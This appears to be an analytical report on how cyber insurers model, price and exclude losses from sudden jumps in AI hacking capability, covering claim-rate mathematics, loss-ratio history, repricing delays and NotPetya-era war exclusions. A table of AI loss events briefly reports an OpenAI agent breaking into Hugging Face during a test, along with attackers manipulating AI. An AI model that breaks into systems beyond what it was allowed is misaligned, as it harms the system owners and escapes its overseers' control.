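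Hurricane modellers also have to allow for change. Verisk sets its expected level of hazard above the historical record, partly because the seas are warming. But that warming is gradual and measurable. Cyber attackers, unlike hurricanes, also change their methods in response to defences. Guy Carpenter says attacks come in waves. Ransomware surged, for example, until companies closed exposed network ports and improved their backups. The broker expects AI to bring the waves closer together.

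Small details also matter more in cyber attacks than in hurricanes. Moody's points out in *Cyber is uncertain, probabilistic and chaotic* that an insurer's hurricane losses hardly change if the storm comes ashore a hundred yards away, so one simulated storm can stand for many similar ones. In a cyber attack, a company may lose everything because it installed an update on Friday instead of Monday. Moody's estimates that a cyber model built from fixed scenarios would need billions of them.

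Modellers also have few real disasters to check their work against. *Economy shows resilience to recent cyber attacks*, a CyberCube article in InsuranceERM, identifies only one event in the period it examined, NotPetya in 2017, that cost insurers at least a tenth of their premiums.

Catastrophe models leave out some serious attacks. The Cyber Industry Steering Group's *Multi-client targeted attacks*, a 2026 paper by Moody's, the broker Gallagher, the insurer AXIS and the reinsurer Munich Re, says modellers concentrate on events that cause small or moderate losses at many companies. They can miss a series of attacks that causes very large losses at a few similar companies, such as the 2025 attacks on the British retailers Co-op, Harrods and Marks & Spencer. Modellers would struggle to list every combination of industry, country and software that might attract such a series. If AI made these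 tailored attacks cheap, an insurer's losses could rise sharply from events its model leaves out.

### The mathematics of a changing rate

A jump could also raise the number of ordinary claims from separate attacks. Actuaries often assume that the annual number of claims follows a Poisson distribution, which means that claims arrive independently at a constant average rate. The variance of the count then equals its mean.

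Suppose instead that there are two kinds of year. In a normal year the average number of claims is m. In a year of raised threat, which has probability p, the average is k times as high. An insurer that doesn't know which kind of year is coming should expect:

Mean = m(1 + p(k − 1))

Variance = m(1 + p(k − 1)) + p(1 − p)(k − 1)²m²

The first part of the variance is the ordinary random variation of a Poisson distribution. The second part comes from not knowing the rate, and is the variance of a quantity that equals km with probability p and m otherwise.

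Suppose an insurer with 10,000 policies expects 500 claims in a normal year, but has a 10% chance of a year in which claims double. The mean is 500 × 1.1 = 550. The variance is 550 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 500² = 23,050, so the standard deviation is about 152. If the insurer knew that the rate was 550, the standard deviation would be only 23. Even the larger standard deviation describes the outcomes poorly, because the insurer would have about 500 claims in nine years out of ten, about 1,000 in the other, and almost never 550.

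Selling more policies reduces only the part of the variation that comes from ordinary luck:

| Policies | Mean number of claims | Standard deviation if the rate is known | Standard deviation if the rate may double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 55 | 13% of the mean | 30% of the mean |
| 10,000 | 550 | 4% | 28% |
| 100,000 | 5,500 | 1.3% | 27% |
| 1,000,000 | 55,000 | 0.4% | 27% |

However large the pool, the standard deviation never falls below about 27% of the mean, because a year of raised threat affects every policy. The insurer has to cover that risk with capital or reinsurance. How much it needs depends heavily on p and k, as these figures for the 10,000 policies show:

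| Chance of a raised year (p) | Claims multiply by (k) | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 510 | 74 |
| 10% | 2 | 550 | 152 |
| 10% | 3 | 600 | 301 |
| 2% | 10 | 590 | 630 |

The last two rows have almost the same mean, so an insurer that charged only for expected claims would set nearly the same price for both. But it would have to be ready for about 1,500 claims in one case and about 5,000 in the other.

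Insurers can learn very little about either number from past claims. If an insurer has ten years of records and one was a year of raised threat, the 95% confidence interval for p runs from 0.3% to 45%, and the insurer can estimate k from only that one year. If all ten years were normal, p could still be as high as 26%. These ranges are valid only if the chance of a raised year stays constant, which is doubtful while AI is improving quickly.

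The formula also leaves out the size of each claim. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) cites research by Sun, Xu and Zhao that found the number and size of claims rising together in data breaches caused by hacking, although actuaries commonly assume the two are unrelated. If a jump doubled the number of claims and made each one 25% more expensive, the insurer's costs would be two and a half times as high.

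### Sudden changes in past cyber losses

A longer history of cyber incidents might show how often their rate has jumped before. In *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023) looked for structural breaks, which are sudden changes in a trend. Their largest database held 111,253 incidents, mostly in the United States.

When they assumed that malicious incidents increased along straight lines, they found four breaks. Growth sped up in November 2015, turned into a decline in March 2018, resumed in June 2019 and sped up again in July 2020. They then repeated the test on a logarithmic scale, on which growth by a constant percentage appears as a straight line. Only a dip between March 2018 and December 2019 remained, and it disappeared in their most cautious version. They concluded that malicious incidents had grown exponentially for two decades without a fundamental change.

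An insurer could therefore count three sudden increases in this record or none, depending on the trend it expected, and the two counts would give very different values of p. The evidence favours exponential growth, which suggests that some apparent jumps in cyber risk were steady percentage growth that an insurer could have planned for. It is weaker evidence about jumps in AI capability, because the data end around 2021, before attackers had today's models. The data also cover incidents rather than claims per policy, and the number of companies that attackers could reach was growing too.

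Delays in reporting make a new jump hard to see. In the largest database, half of incidents went unnoticed for more than 33 days, and the average was 182 days. The database's staff then took more than two years, on average, to add each one. Eling and colleagues reconstructed how the database looked in 2009, 2013, 2017 and 2021. Each time, malicious incidents seemed to have fallen recently because many of the latest ones were still missing. An insurer relying on such data could think attacks were declining while they were rising fast.

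Eling and colleagues also found that very large losses are common enough to make averages unreliable. They measured this with a tail index, which is lower when extreme losses are more common, and most of their estimates were below 1. At an index of 0.8, losses above $100 million are only about six times rarer than losses above $10 million. Below 1, the average loss is infinite in theory, and in practice the recorded average keeps rising as larger losses arrive. Policy limits solve this problem for a single policy, but they don't stop one event from causing thousands of claims. One database showed an increase in the severity of typical losses after 2018, but another did not.

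### Models with changing rates

Modellers have several ways to let the rate change during a simulation. One is a regime-switching model, in which the world moves at random between a calm state and a dangerous one. Suppose the insurer with 500 claims in a normal year thinks that each month the calm state has a 1% chance of ending and the dangerous state has a 10% chance, and that claims arrive twice as fast in the dangerous state. The insurer should then expect about 520 claims if the year begins in the calm state and about 805 if it begins in the dangerous one.

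This helps an insurer decide how much to charge at renewal after a jump, but the insurer also needs to know how long the danger will last, as well as how likely it is to begin. The waves that Guy Carpenter describes suggest that defenders eventually catch up. But if a new AI model made attacks permanently easier, the insurer should expect 1,000 claims instead of 805.

Other models allow attacks to cause more attacks. *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026) describes how researchers moved from Poisson models to Hawkes processes, in which each incident temporarily makes others more likely, and to epidemic models. *A Bivariate Compound Dynamic Contagion Process for Cyber Insurance* (Jang and Oh, 2020) combines a Hawkes process with sudden outside shocks, which could include the release of a powerful AI model. If each attack causes 0.5 more on average, 100 original attacks become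 200 in total. If AI made it easier for criminals to copy one another and raised that average to 0.75, the total would be 400, and the number of claims could double.

Bayesian updating lets an insurer revise its estimate as claims arrive. Suppose the same insurer begins the year thinking there is a 10% chance that claims will run at twice the normal rate. It would expect about 42 claims in January at the normal rate and 83 at the higher one. If it received 60 claims, it would put the chance of the higher rate at about 9%. If it received 65, the chance would rise to 77%, and if it received 70, to 99%. An insurer that started at only 1% would still be 91% sure of the higher rate after 70 claims.

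Insurers can recognise a jump from its claims even if they started with different estimates of p, because the claims soon outweigh those estimates. They do need the claims to be reported promptly, and they can't predict from one month of claims whether another jump will follow. Recognising a jump also doesn't change the price of policies already sold.

Insurers have to turn expert opinion into numbers to set a price before any claims arrive. Milliman's *Know your cyber blind spots* (2021) describes the PERT distribution, which needs only a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. Its average gives the most likely value four times the weight of each of the others. If experts think a jump would most likely multiply claims by 1.5, with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 4, the average is 1.8. If they raise the maximum to 10, the average becomes 2.8. The average depends heavily on the maximum,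 which is the number experts know least about.

Experts can make better guesses by asking how AI would have changed a past attack. Guy Carpenter and CyberCube did this for the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax. The intruders ran about 9,000 searches of the company's databases, and only 265 found personal information. AI could have found more of the valuable data with fewer searches and hidden the traffic that exposed the intruders. This exercise identifies which steps of an attack AI would speed up, but it doesn't show how many more companies would have suffered an attack.

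Governments could prompt insurers to do more of this work. American insurers that cover terrorism already have to model an attack chosen each year by the Federal Insurance Office, part of the Treasury. Trout and colleagues suggest that the office choose an attack carried out with AI.

### CyberCube's allowance for a bad year

After Anthropic announced Mythos, CyberCube estimated a 25% chance that an insurer's loss ratio would be 10 points above plan, a 10% chance that it would be 20 points above, and a low single-digit percentage chance that it would be 30 points above. For an insurer that planned on a loss ratio of 50%, those increases would mean 20%, 40% and 60% more in claims than planned. The estimates cover changes in the number and size of losses, and CyberCube warns that falling insurance prices could make such increases more likely.

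The three figures closely match a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 15 points. If that curve also held for larger rises, the 75-point rise that would result from claims tripling after three months would have a chance of less than one in a million. CyberCube doesn't claim this, and an insurer would be unwise to assume it. Someone who thinks the tripling has a one-in-ten chance could accept CyberCube's first two figures and still disagree completely about the risk of a jump.

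Past losses can't settle whether CyberCube's estimate of the chance of a 30-point rise in loss ratios is too low. American loss ratios rose by that much in 2019, but if the yearly chance were 3%, there would still be a 26% chance of at least one such year in a decade.

CyberCube's catastrophe model also has a "High" frequency mode, which simulates more frequent attacks. It is meant for times when attacks become easier to launch or attackers care less about drawing attention, and CyberCube said after Mythos that both might now be true. According to CyberCube's *Portfolio Manager*, users can change the frequency and severity settings. An insurer that runs the model in normal and High modes can see how much more capital it would need in a dangerous year. The High mode includes an assumption about k in the earlier formula, but the insurer still has to choose p.

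In the Casualty Actuarial Society magazine article *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw?*, Weiss suggests that actuaries revisit their frequency assumptions because of Mythos, particularly for failures at suppliers such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure.

### Shared AI and cloud providers

CyberCube has also begun to extend its list of events to AI. In September 2026 Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, sorted possible AI losses into six families for the company:

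| Event family | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | The way AI works breaks the law or creates liability | A copyright suit over training data led the legal research company Ross Intelligence to close |
| Output generation failure | AI gives a person bad information | Deloitte Australia partly refunded a government report containing invented citations |
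| Automated decision failure | AI makes a harmful decision itself | An OpenAI agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test |
| AI physical perils | AI causes injury or damages property | A jury awarded $243 million after a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot |
| Adversarial exploitation | Attackers use AI or manipulate it | One attacker compromised more than 600 network security devices in at least 55 countries |
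| Supply chain and dependency failure | An AI model or its supplier fails or becomes unavailable | Anthropic's Fable 5 went offline three days after its release |

Insurers can use the list to check which of their policies might pay for each kind of event. It contains no frequencies or loss estimates, so it covers only the first step in building a catastrophe model.

The last family has the greatest potential for accumulation. The Fable 5 case shows how AI suppliers differ from the cloud companies that modellers already study. Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July because of negotiations with the American government, although there had been no attack or technical fault. A modeller could not estimate the frequency of such an event from records of cloud outages. Leung and colleagues add that an AI model failure has no obvious measure of severity, like a hurricane's wind speed, from which to estimate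 the damage.

Insurers also struggle to work out the footprint of an AI failure. An external scan can show that a company uses Claude, but not whether it uses Claude to draft emails or to approve payments. An insurer can ask, but Laux and colleagues expect even honest answers to be incomplete and soon out of date. They think insurers will need to observe their customers' systems more often, with their consent. A jump in capability makes the problem worse, since a company that used AI for emails in January may let the next model approve payments in June.

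Spreading the risk is difficult too. A faulty model update affects all of a provider's customers at once, as *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) points out, and there are few other providers whose customers an insurer could also cover.

Insurers already have the mathematics for losses that happen together, but according to *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), they lack the loss data on AI catastrophes to estimate how strongly customers' losses are linked. The paper says their only option is to borrow estimates from similar events, such as cloud outages, attacks through software suppliers and past model updates that went wrong. This is reasonable for an AI provider that goes offline for a day, but less useful for a model that keeps running and makes the same expensive mistake for thousands of companies.

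### How far rival models disagree

Competing modellers give very different answers even for the same set of policies. Guy Carpenter ran three leading models on a portfolio representing the whole cyber insurance market in 2024, when premiums were about $16.6 billion:

| Model | 1-in-50 loss | 1-in-200 loss |
|---|---|---|
| CyberCube, version 5.5 | $24.9 billion | $45.6 billion |
| Guidewire Cyence, version M7 | $9.3 billion | $24.1 billion |
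| Moody's, version 8 | $6.7 billion | $20.1 billion |

An insurer with a typical 1% share of that market would put its 1-in-200 loss at $201 million using Moody's model and $456 million using CyberCube's. The modellers differ mainly over how many companies an event would reach and how often such events would happen. They agree fairly closely about data theft, which has many past cases, but much less about cloud disasters, which have few. They would probably disagree even more about the failure of an AI provider.

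These results predate Mythos, and CyberCube has since replaced the version that Guy Carpenter tested, but the disagreement has lasted for years. RMS (2019), now part of Moody's, reported that the first such comparison, which used 46 American companies, found no consensus on how likely or costly extreme events were. Guy Carpenter's *Refocusing the Lens* (2024) ran 50,000 identical risks through newer versions of the three leading models and found that their loss estimates were not necessarily converging. Guidewire had just removed some of its most severe events as implausible, while CyberCube had increased the number of companies hit in its worst ones, although neither had a new cyber catastrophe to learn from.

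The highest model estimate of the 1-in-200 loss is 2.3 times the lowest. In the invented three-event model, doubling the frequency of every event only doubled that loss, so an insurer's choice of model can matter more than a large change in the threat. Basing a price for a capability jump on any single model would be risky.

Comparisons within one model are more useful. An insurer can double or triple the frequency of attacks, or simulate a week-long outage at a major AI provider, and see when its capital would run out and which shared suppliers cause most of the loss. It can then buy reinsurance or reduce its exposure to those suppliers without an agreed probability of a jump. But it would still need that probability to charge customers the right amount for the protection.

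## Whether insurers can reprice before the losses arrive

Insurers can raise their prices after a jump in AI capability even if they can't estimate how likely one is. How well this protects them depends on how many claims arrive before their policies come up for renewal.

### The cost of waiting for renewals

Take an insurer that earns $100 million a year in premiums and expects $55 million in claims. Its one-year policies start evenly through the year, so on any given day the average policy has six months left. If the claim rate doubles today, and the insurer charges the right price on every renewal from now on, the policies it has already sold still bring half a year of extra claims:

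Unpriced claims = $55 million × ½ = $27.5 million

About three-quarters of that, $20.6 million, arrives in the first six months, while most of the old policies are still running. Over the whole year after the jump, the insurer has $110 million in claims and $150 million in premiums, because half of its cover is at the old price and half is at double that price. Its loss ratio is 73% instead of 55%, even though it raised its price on the first day.

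If the insurer starts charging for the higher rate a fraction w of a year before it arrives, the unpriced claims fall to $27.5 million × (1 − w)². If it starts a fraction d of a year late, they rise to $27.5 million + $55 million × d, because every policy renewed during the delay runs for a full year at the old price.

| When the insurer starts charging the right price | Unpriced claims |
|---|---|
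| 6 months before the claim rate doubles | $6.9 million |
| 3 months before | $15.5 million |
| The same day | $27.5 million |
| 3 months after | $41.3 million |
| 6 months after | $55 million |
| 12 months after | $82.5 million |

Open-weight models have trailed closed ones at hacking by roughly six months, so an insurer that started repricing as soon as a developer announced a restricted model might avoid three-quarters of the loss. But it would have to persuade customers to pay more to cover attacks that hadn't happened yet, while competitors were still charging the old price.

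Competition can make a one-time loss recur every year. If rivals' prices limit the insurer to half the increase it needs, it has $41.3 million in unpriced claims in the first year and $27.5 million in each later year until market prices catch up. It could stop the losses by refusing to renew its policies, but its customers would then have to look for cover elsewhere.

Catastrophe bonds fix a price for longer, which helps the insurer at the investors' expense if the risk rises. Suppose investors put $100 million into a three-year bond with a 2% yearly chance of losing it all, and that chance doubles after the first year. For the next two years they bear an extra $2 million a year in expected losses for the same interest. When the bond matures, they can demand a higher rate or decline to reinvest.

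These bonds would do little for the insurer in the example, because most pay only for a single enormous event. They are also scarce. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* counts one new cyber bond in 2026 up to mid-July, a $35 million deal by the reinsurer Hannover Re that covers cloud outages. The report attributes this scarcity more to cheap reinsurance than to reluctant investors, although investors worry that slow claims could tie up their money past a bond's scheduled end.

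### American loss ratios since 2017

The best evidence on repricing comes from the United States, where insurers report their cyber results to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), a body of state regulators. Most published loss ratios, including Aon's and AM Best's, are based on these filings.

| Year | Loss ratio | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 32% | WannaCry and NotPetya attacks |
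| 2018 | 35% | |
| 2019 | 45% | Ransom demands climb from the autumn |
| 2020 | 67% | Ransomware surge and pandemic |
| 2021 | 66% | Steep price rises |
| 2022 | 45% | |
| 2023 | 40% to 49% | Prices begin to fall |
| 2024 | 49% | CrowdStrike outage |
| 2025 | 53% | Prices still falling |

The figures for 2017 to 2020 come from a chart in *The Most Undervalued Asset in Insurance*. Those for 2021 and 2022 come from Aon, as reported in *US Cyber Insurers Saw Improved Performance in 2021 as Loss Ratio Drops* (2022) and *US Cyber Insurers' Performance Improved in 2022 Amid Favorable Trends*. The 2023 range combines an estimate by the American Academy of Actuaries with AM Best's finding that the ratio rose in both of the next two years.

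Trout treats 2017 as a success for insurers. WannaCry cost them $60 million and NotPetya $3 billion, yet the cyber loss ratio was lower than in earlier years and premiums stayed stable. This is weak evidence that cyber insurers had priced such attacks well, because property policies bore most of NotPetya's cost. All other policies worldwide bore only about $450 million of it.

The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 is a better test, since insurers had largely dealt with silent cover by then. Trout cites estimates of $400 million to $1.5 billion in insured losses. NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) counted nearly 50,000 claims in 2024, almost 40% more than the year before, on the same number of policies. But insurers closed nearly three times as many claims without payment as with payment, and the loss ratio stayed below 50%. Insurers also cut their prices, which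 AM Best's *Best’s Market Segment Report* gives as the main reason premiums fell by 2.3%. Doubling prices because of the number of claims would have been a mistake.

Small changes in these loss ratios may not mean much. *Cyber market report 2024* (2024) notes that it is unclear whether insurers include losses they expect but haven't yet heard about. According to NAIC's *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2024), Starr, a large insurer, reported a loss ratio of zero in 2023. It reported 96% in 2024, and that change alone would add about 3.5 points to the national figure.

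### How insurers repriced after the ransomware surge

The ransomware surge is the closest precedent for a capability jump because it was a lasting rise in the cost of claims, while WannaCry, NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage were single events.

Loss ratios for American cyber insurance rose by about 10 points in 2019 and 22 in 2020. CyberCube is about right that they rose by 30 points, but it dates the whole rise to 2019. No single year since 2017 has had a 30-point rise. NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2021) gives an average loss ratio of 44.6% for the 20 largest groups in 2019 and 66.9% in 2020. AM Best's figures, in Insurance Journal's *Insurers Must Totally Reassess Approach to ‘Grim’ Cyber Insurance Market* (2021), are almost the same.

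CyberCube may still be right that the worst underwriting happened in 2019. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Cyber Insurance Market Hardens* estimates that cyber policies written at Lloyd's in 2019 will have a loss ratio of 129%, compared with 37% for those written in 2015. If the 2019 policies started evenly through the year, half of their cover fell in 2020. Insurers had set the price before the worst of the surge and could not change it.

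Insurers were also slow to change their prices. NAIC found that the number of policies grew by 21.3% in 2020 and premiums by 21.7%, so the average price rose by only 0.38%, while insurers' loss ratio rose by half. Brokers reported increases of 10% to 30% in the last quarter of the year, about twelve months after ransom demands began to climb. In the invented example, a twelve-month delay triples the unpriced claims to $82.5 million, although the real surge built up more gradually.

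When cyber insurance prices did rise, they rose sharply. American insurers' total cyber premiums grew by 75% in 2021 while the number of policies fell by 7%, so the average premium per policy rose by 88%. It rose by another 44% in 2022. Some of this increase may reflect larger customers or different kinds of policy, but *The Most Undervalued Asset in Insurance* also found that prices more than doubled from the start of 2020.

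Insurers changed their terms as well. According to NAIC, they raised deductibles, lowered limits for particular kinds of loss, and cut the maximum cover for some industries from $10 million to $5 million. Insurers also began to scan applicants' networks before deciding whether to offer cover, and many insisted on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

The loss ratio barely moved in 2021, partly because many policies sold at 2020 prices were still in force. It returned to its 2019 level in 2022, more than two years after the first signs of trouble. Customers also had better security by then, so higher prices account for only part of the improvement.

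The industry got through this fairly easily. An extra 22 points on the $2.43 billion in premiums that American insurers earned in 2020 comes to about $540 million, and cyber insurance was only 0.38% of their property and casualty business. Loss ratios varied widely, though, from 25% to 114% among the 20 biggest groups. A doubling of claims would be about twice as large a shock as the 2020 one, in a market that now collects more than two and a half times as much in premiums.

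### What caused the surge

CyberCube blames new criminal tools. In 2019 gangs expanded ransomware-as-a-service, in which they rent their malware to other criminals. Researchers also disclosed BlueKeep that year, a serious flaw in the remote access feature of older Windows versions.

Trout blames the pandemic for the rise in cyber insurers' loss ratios. Companies sent their staff home with little time to secure their connections, and criminals exploited people's fear and their reliance on official advice, which was easy to fake. On this account, insurers had priced cyber risk adequately but failed to foresee a pandemic. Trout adds that loss ratios and premiums have since returned to their earlier levels.

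Loss ratios fell again, but by NAIC's figures the average premium per policy in 2024 was about 2.4 times its 2019 level. Higher prices and stricter security would have lowered the ratio whatever had caused the surge. The timing also counts against the pandemic as the only cause, since about 10 points of the 32-point rise came in 2019. Ransom demands had mostly been below $20,000 for years, but in autumn 2019 demands for more than $1 million were no longer rare. The other 22 points came in 2020, when home working gave criminals many more remote connections to attack. Both explanations are probably partly right.

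If CyberCube is right, the surge happened because criminals suddenly got better tools, and a widely available hacking model could cause another. The tools would remain available, so insurers would need permanently higher prices or safer customers.

Trout's explanation is more reassuring about cyber insurance than about other kinds, because everyone in the cyber market now knows that AI could increase attacks. In other markets, a jump could cause losses through a side effect that no underwriter has connected with AI, much as few had connected a virus with ransomware. Insurers would then start repricing late because they would first have to work out what was happening.

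### Prices since Mythos

Swiss Re estimates that cyber insurance prices fell by about 13% worldwide in 2025 and 5% in 2026, making the same cover about 17% cheaper over the two years. An insurer that collected $100 million in premiums from a set of policies in 2024 would collect about $83 million from them in 2026. If claims stayed at $55 million, its loss ratio would rise from 55% to 67%, as high as the American ratio in 2020, even with no increase in attacks.

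The decline slowed mainly because American insurers, whose profits were under pressure, cut prices more slowly. The broker Marsh recorded a 3% fall in the United States in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 7% worldwide (*Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 4 Percent in Q4 2025* (2026)), and almost flat US prices in early 2026. Beinsure's *US commercial property insurance rates fall 14.5% as market softens* (2026) reports that American cyber prices were broadly flat from April to June, the first quarter after Anthropic announced Mythos. However, AM Best analyst Christopher Graham said in June that the decline was accelerating (Mixides, *AM Best reports split in US cyber insurance market* (2026)).

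Neither account shows insurers raising prices because of Mythos. In October, Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said that AI had increased cyber risk tenfold. Sellers (2026) observed in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* that such warnings had not yet affected what insurers charged.

Many in the industry think prices are still high enough, including insurers and brokers interviewed by Dyson (2026). Serena France-Hayhurst of Marsh said that prices remain above their pre-2019 levels and that claims are manageable, but also called the British market "a bit of a bloodbath", with price cuts averaging 7% overall and 19% for companies with revenues of £1 billion to £5 billion. David Warr of the insurer QBE was comfortable with current prices but was seeing more claims, and expected the market to respond if that continued.

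Adrien Robinson of The Hartford told Snape, in *Cyber insurers warn AI risks outpacing market pricing*, that prices felt "a little disconnected" from the risk, and compared this with insurers' slowness to price climate change. Bob Parisi of Munich Re said that cyber insurance hadn't yet had its Hurricane Katrina.

The two groups are partly talking about different things. A loss ratio of 53% supports the view that prices cover today's claims, while Robinson is worried about how attacks will develop. Warr's approach of waiting for more claims is sensible if claims increase slowly, but after a jump it would put the insurer in the lower rows of the table of delays.

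Insurers may also take longer than they did in 2020 to learn from claims that their prices are wrong, and could keep selling policies at those prices in the meantime. AM Best found that claims by third parties, such as customers suing over stolen data, are rising by 30%, and these take longer to settle than ransomware claims.

### Why spare capital keeps prices down

Currat and colleagues distinguish the technical price from the market price. Actuaries calculate the technical price from expected losses and uncertainty. The market price also depends on competition and on how much capital insurers want to put to use, so it can fall while the technical price rises.

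In the invented $4,000 policy, the expected loss was $2,000. Suppose every insurer agrees that AI has raised it by a fifth, to $2,400. With the same loadings as before, the price should go up to about $4,570. But one insurer has capital sitting idle. It drops the $500 ambiguity loading and accepts a return of 5% of the premium instead of 10%:

Price = ($2,400 + $300) ÷ (1 − 0.20 − 0.05) = $3,600

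The policy is now 10% cheaper, although nobody disputes that the risk has grown. The cheaper insurer still expects a small profit in an ordinary year, but it has given up the part of the premium meant to cover uncertainty, which would help most after a jump. Its competitors must match the price, lose the customer or offer something extra.

Dyson reports that insurers are broadening their cover as prices fall, for example by designing policies for small suppliers that lose income when an attack stops a large customer's production. S&P Global Ratings warns that wider cover for failures at suppliers adds to accumulation risk. An index that tracks only prices therefore understates how much more risk insurers are accepting for each dollar of premium.

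Capital is also plentiful outside cyber insurance. Commercial insurance prices of all kinds fell 5% worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, the ninth quarterly fall in a row, according to *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization* (Hemenway, 2026). An insurer short of profitable business elsewhere has more reason to compete for cyber customers.

S&P Global Ratings thinks prices will most likely rise gradually and keep cyber insurance profitable. It also describes a worse outcome, in which insurers keep undercharging, lose money for several years, and then raise prices sharply and withdraw cover. A jump in AI capability would make the worse outcome more likely, because insurers would already have thin margins and unexpected claims would use up the spare capital that had kept prices low.

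The turn could be abrupt because a few companies make the decision. The NAIC cites research that insurers passed 50% to 65% of the world's cyber premiums to reinsurers in 2022, and an estimate that five reinsurers hold about 62% of that business. If two or three of them cut back after a jump, many insurers would have to raise prices or sell less cover at their next renewals, regardless of their own claims.

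## Whether exclusions limit AI losses or leave them to the courts

If competition stops an insurer from raising its prices, the insurer can still try to exclude a cause of loss that it can't price and charge only for the rest. The exclusion saves the insurer money only if courts read it as the insurer does. After the NotPetya malware attack of 2017, insurers learned that courts might read an exclusion differently.

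### How malware reached property insurance

NotPetya entered the network of the American drug company Merck through M.E.Doc, a program that companies in Ukraine used to send invoices and tax data to the government. Attackers had broken into the systems of M.E.Doc's supplier and hidden malware in the program's updates. According to the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), the malware infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000. Merck says this took its production facilities offline.

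Merck claimed on its property insurance, which consisted of 26 "all risks" policies with total limits of $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. An all-risks policy covers every cause of damage it doesn't exclude, so the insurers carried the risk of malware even if they had never estimated it. Property underwriters look at things like building materials, sprinklers and flood maps, and none of these would have revealed which factories were connected to a Ukrainian tax program.

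Merck's policies expressly treated corrupted data as physical damage and covered income lost when a malicious act stopped the company's systems. The snack company Mondelez, also hit by NotPetya, had a similar contract. Craig Dunn of the broker Aon described it in The Record's *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit* as a property policy that provided some cover for cyber events. Express cover therefore doesn't show that an insurer has priced the risk.

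### The Merck and Mondelez disputes

Merck's insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. Kroll, a consultancy working for the insurers, had concluded with high confidence that people acting for Russia were very likely responsible for NotPetya. Merck disputed this.

The trial court ruled for Merck in December 2021 without deciding who had carried out the attack. It observed that insurers knew cyber attacks were becoming more common but had left the old wording unchanged. Many of the insurers settled, but eight went on to appeal, with about $699 million at stake.

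The insurers argued that "hostile" should cover any government action showing ill will or a desire to harm. The Appellate Division rejected this in May 2023. New Jersey courts read exclusions narrowly and make the insurer prove that one applies, and the judges held that this exclusion required military action. They also found that courts had never applied similar exclusions outside a clear war or concerted military action. An attack on a supplier of accounting software to ordinary businesses fell outside the exclusion, even if a government was behind it. The judges declined to say which cyber attacks the exclusion might reach.

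The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed to hear a further appeal, but the insurers settled with Merck in January 2024, just before the argument, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024). The terms are confidential (Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024)).

Mondelez lost the use of about 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops, and claimed more than $100 million from its insurer, Zurich (Adriano, in *Zurich, Mondelez settle longstanding lawsuit over $100 million claim*). Zurich negotiated at first, then denied the whole claim eleven months after Mondelez filed it (Garrie and Rosen, 2019). Mondelez then sued in Illinois.

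Zurich's exclusion was wider than Merck's in one respect. It applied to loss caused "directly or indirectly" by hostile or warlike action, regardless of any other contributing cause, according to the text reproduced by Masters (2022). That wording would help an insurer if a warlike act had indirectly led to the damage, but it wouldn't have helped under the reasoning in Merck, where the judges found no warlike act. No court decided the point for Mondelez, because the two sides settled on the day their trial was due to close (Wood (2022), in *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close*).

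Two of the largest NotPetya disputes produced only one appeal ruling, which covered one policy wording in one state. Mondelez's claim was open for more than five years and Merck's for six and a half. If a jump in AI capability caused similar disputes in 2027, insurers might not know the full cost of that year's policies until 2033.

### Ending silent cover

In July 2017, eight days after the NotPetya attack, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British insurers, told them to identify and manage the cyber risk hidden in their other policies. They could cover it expressly and charge for it, exclude it clearly, or set a specific limit. The PRA had consulted on these measures the year before, so its concern about silent cover predated the attack.

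In 2019 Lloyd's announced that policies would have to state whether they cover cyber losses, starting with property policies sold from January 2020. King & Wood Mallesons' *Lloyd’s of London announces cyber attack insurance exclusions* explains that insurers could comply by either granting or excluding cover. The rule did much to end silent cover, where a policy does neither, and such cover had fallen by 2022. But the rule did not make insurers price the risk well, because an insurer could comply by adding a sentence that granted cover and leaving the premium unchanged.

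### Excluding attacks by states

In August 2022, Lloyd's went on to tell its insurers to exclude some government-backed attacks from policies sold expressly as cyber insurance. *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024) explains that Lloyd's did this because governments may launch such attacks to disrupt whole countries, which could cause losses across the market at once.

Lloyd's (2022) told an American Treasury committee that the exclusion must remove cover for state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's security or its ability to function. It must also say whether computers outside that country are covered, and how the insurer and customer will decide which state was responsible.

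By 2024 insurers had developed several kinds of clause, which Lloyd's sorted into numbered types. Turk lists them and the rules for using them:

| Type | State-backed attacks that the policy excludes | Use at Lloyd's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | Allowed |
| 2 | Those that form part of a war, and any others that significantly impair a state | Allowed |
| 3 | As type 2, except that outside a war, losses beyond the impaired state keep their cover | Allowed |
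| 4 | As type 3, except that in a war, losses beyond the warring states also keep their cover | Barred since January 2025 |
| 5 | As type 2 or 3, but with impairment judged by whether a state responds with force and infrastructure suffers broadly | Allowed |
| 6 | Clauses with a temporary exemption | Allowed until the exemption ends |
| 7 | No clause, or one that breaks the rules | Barred since July 2024 |

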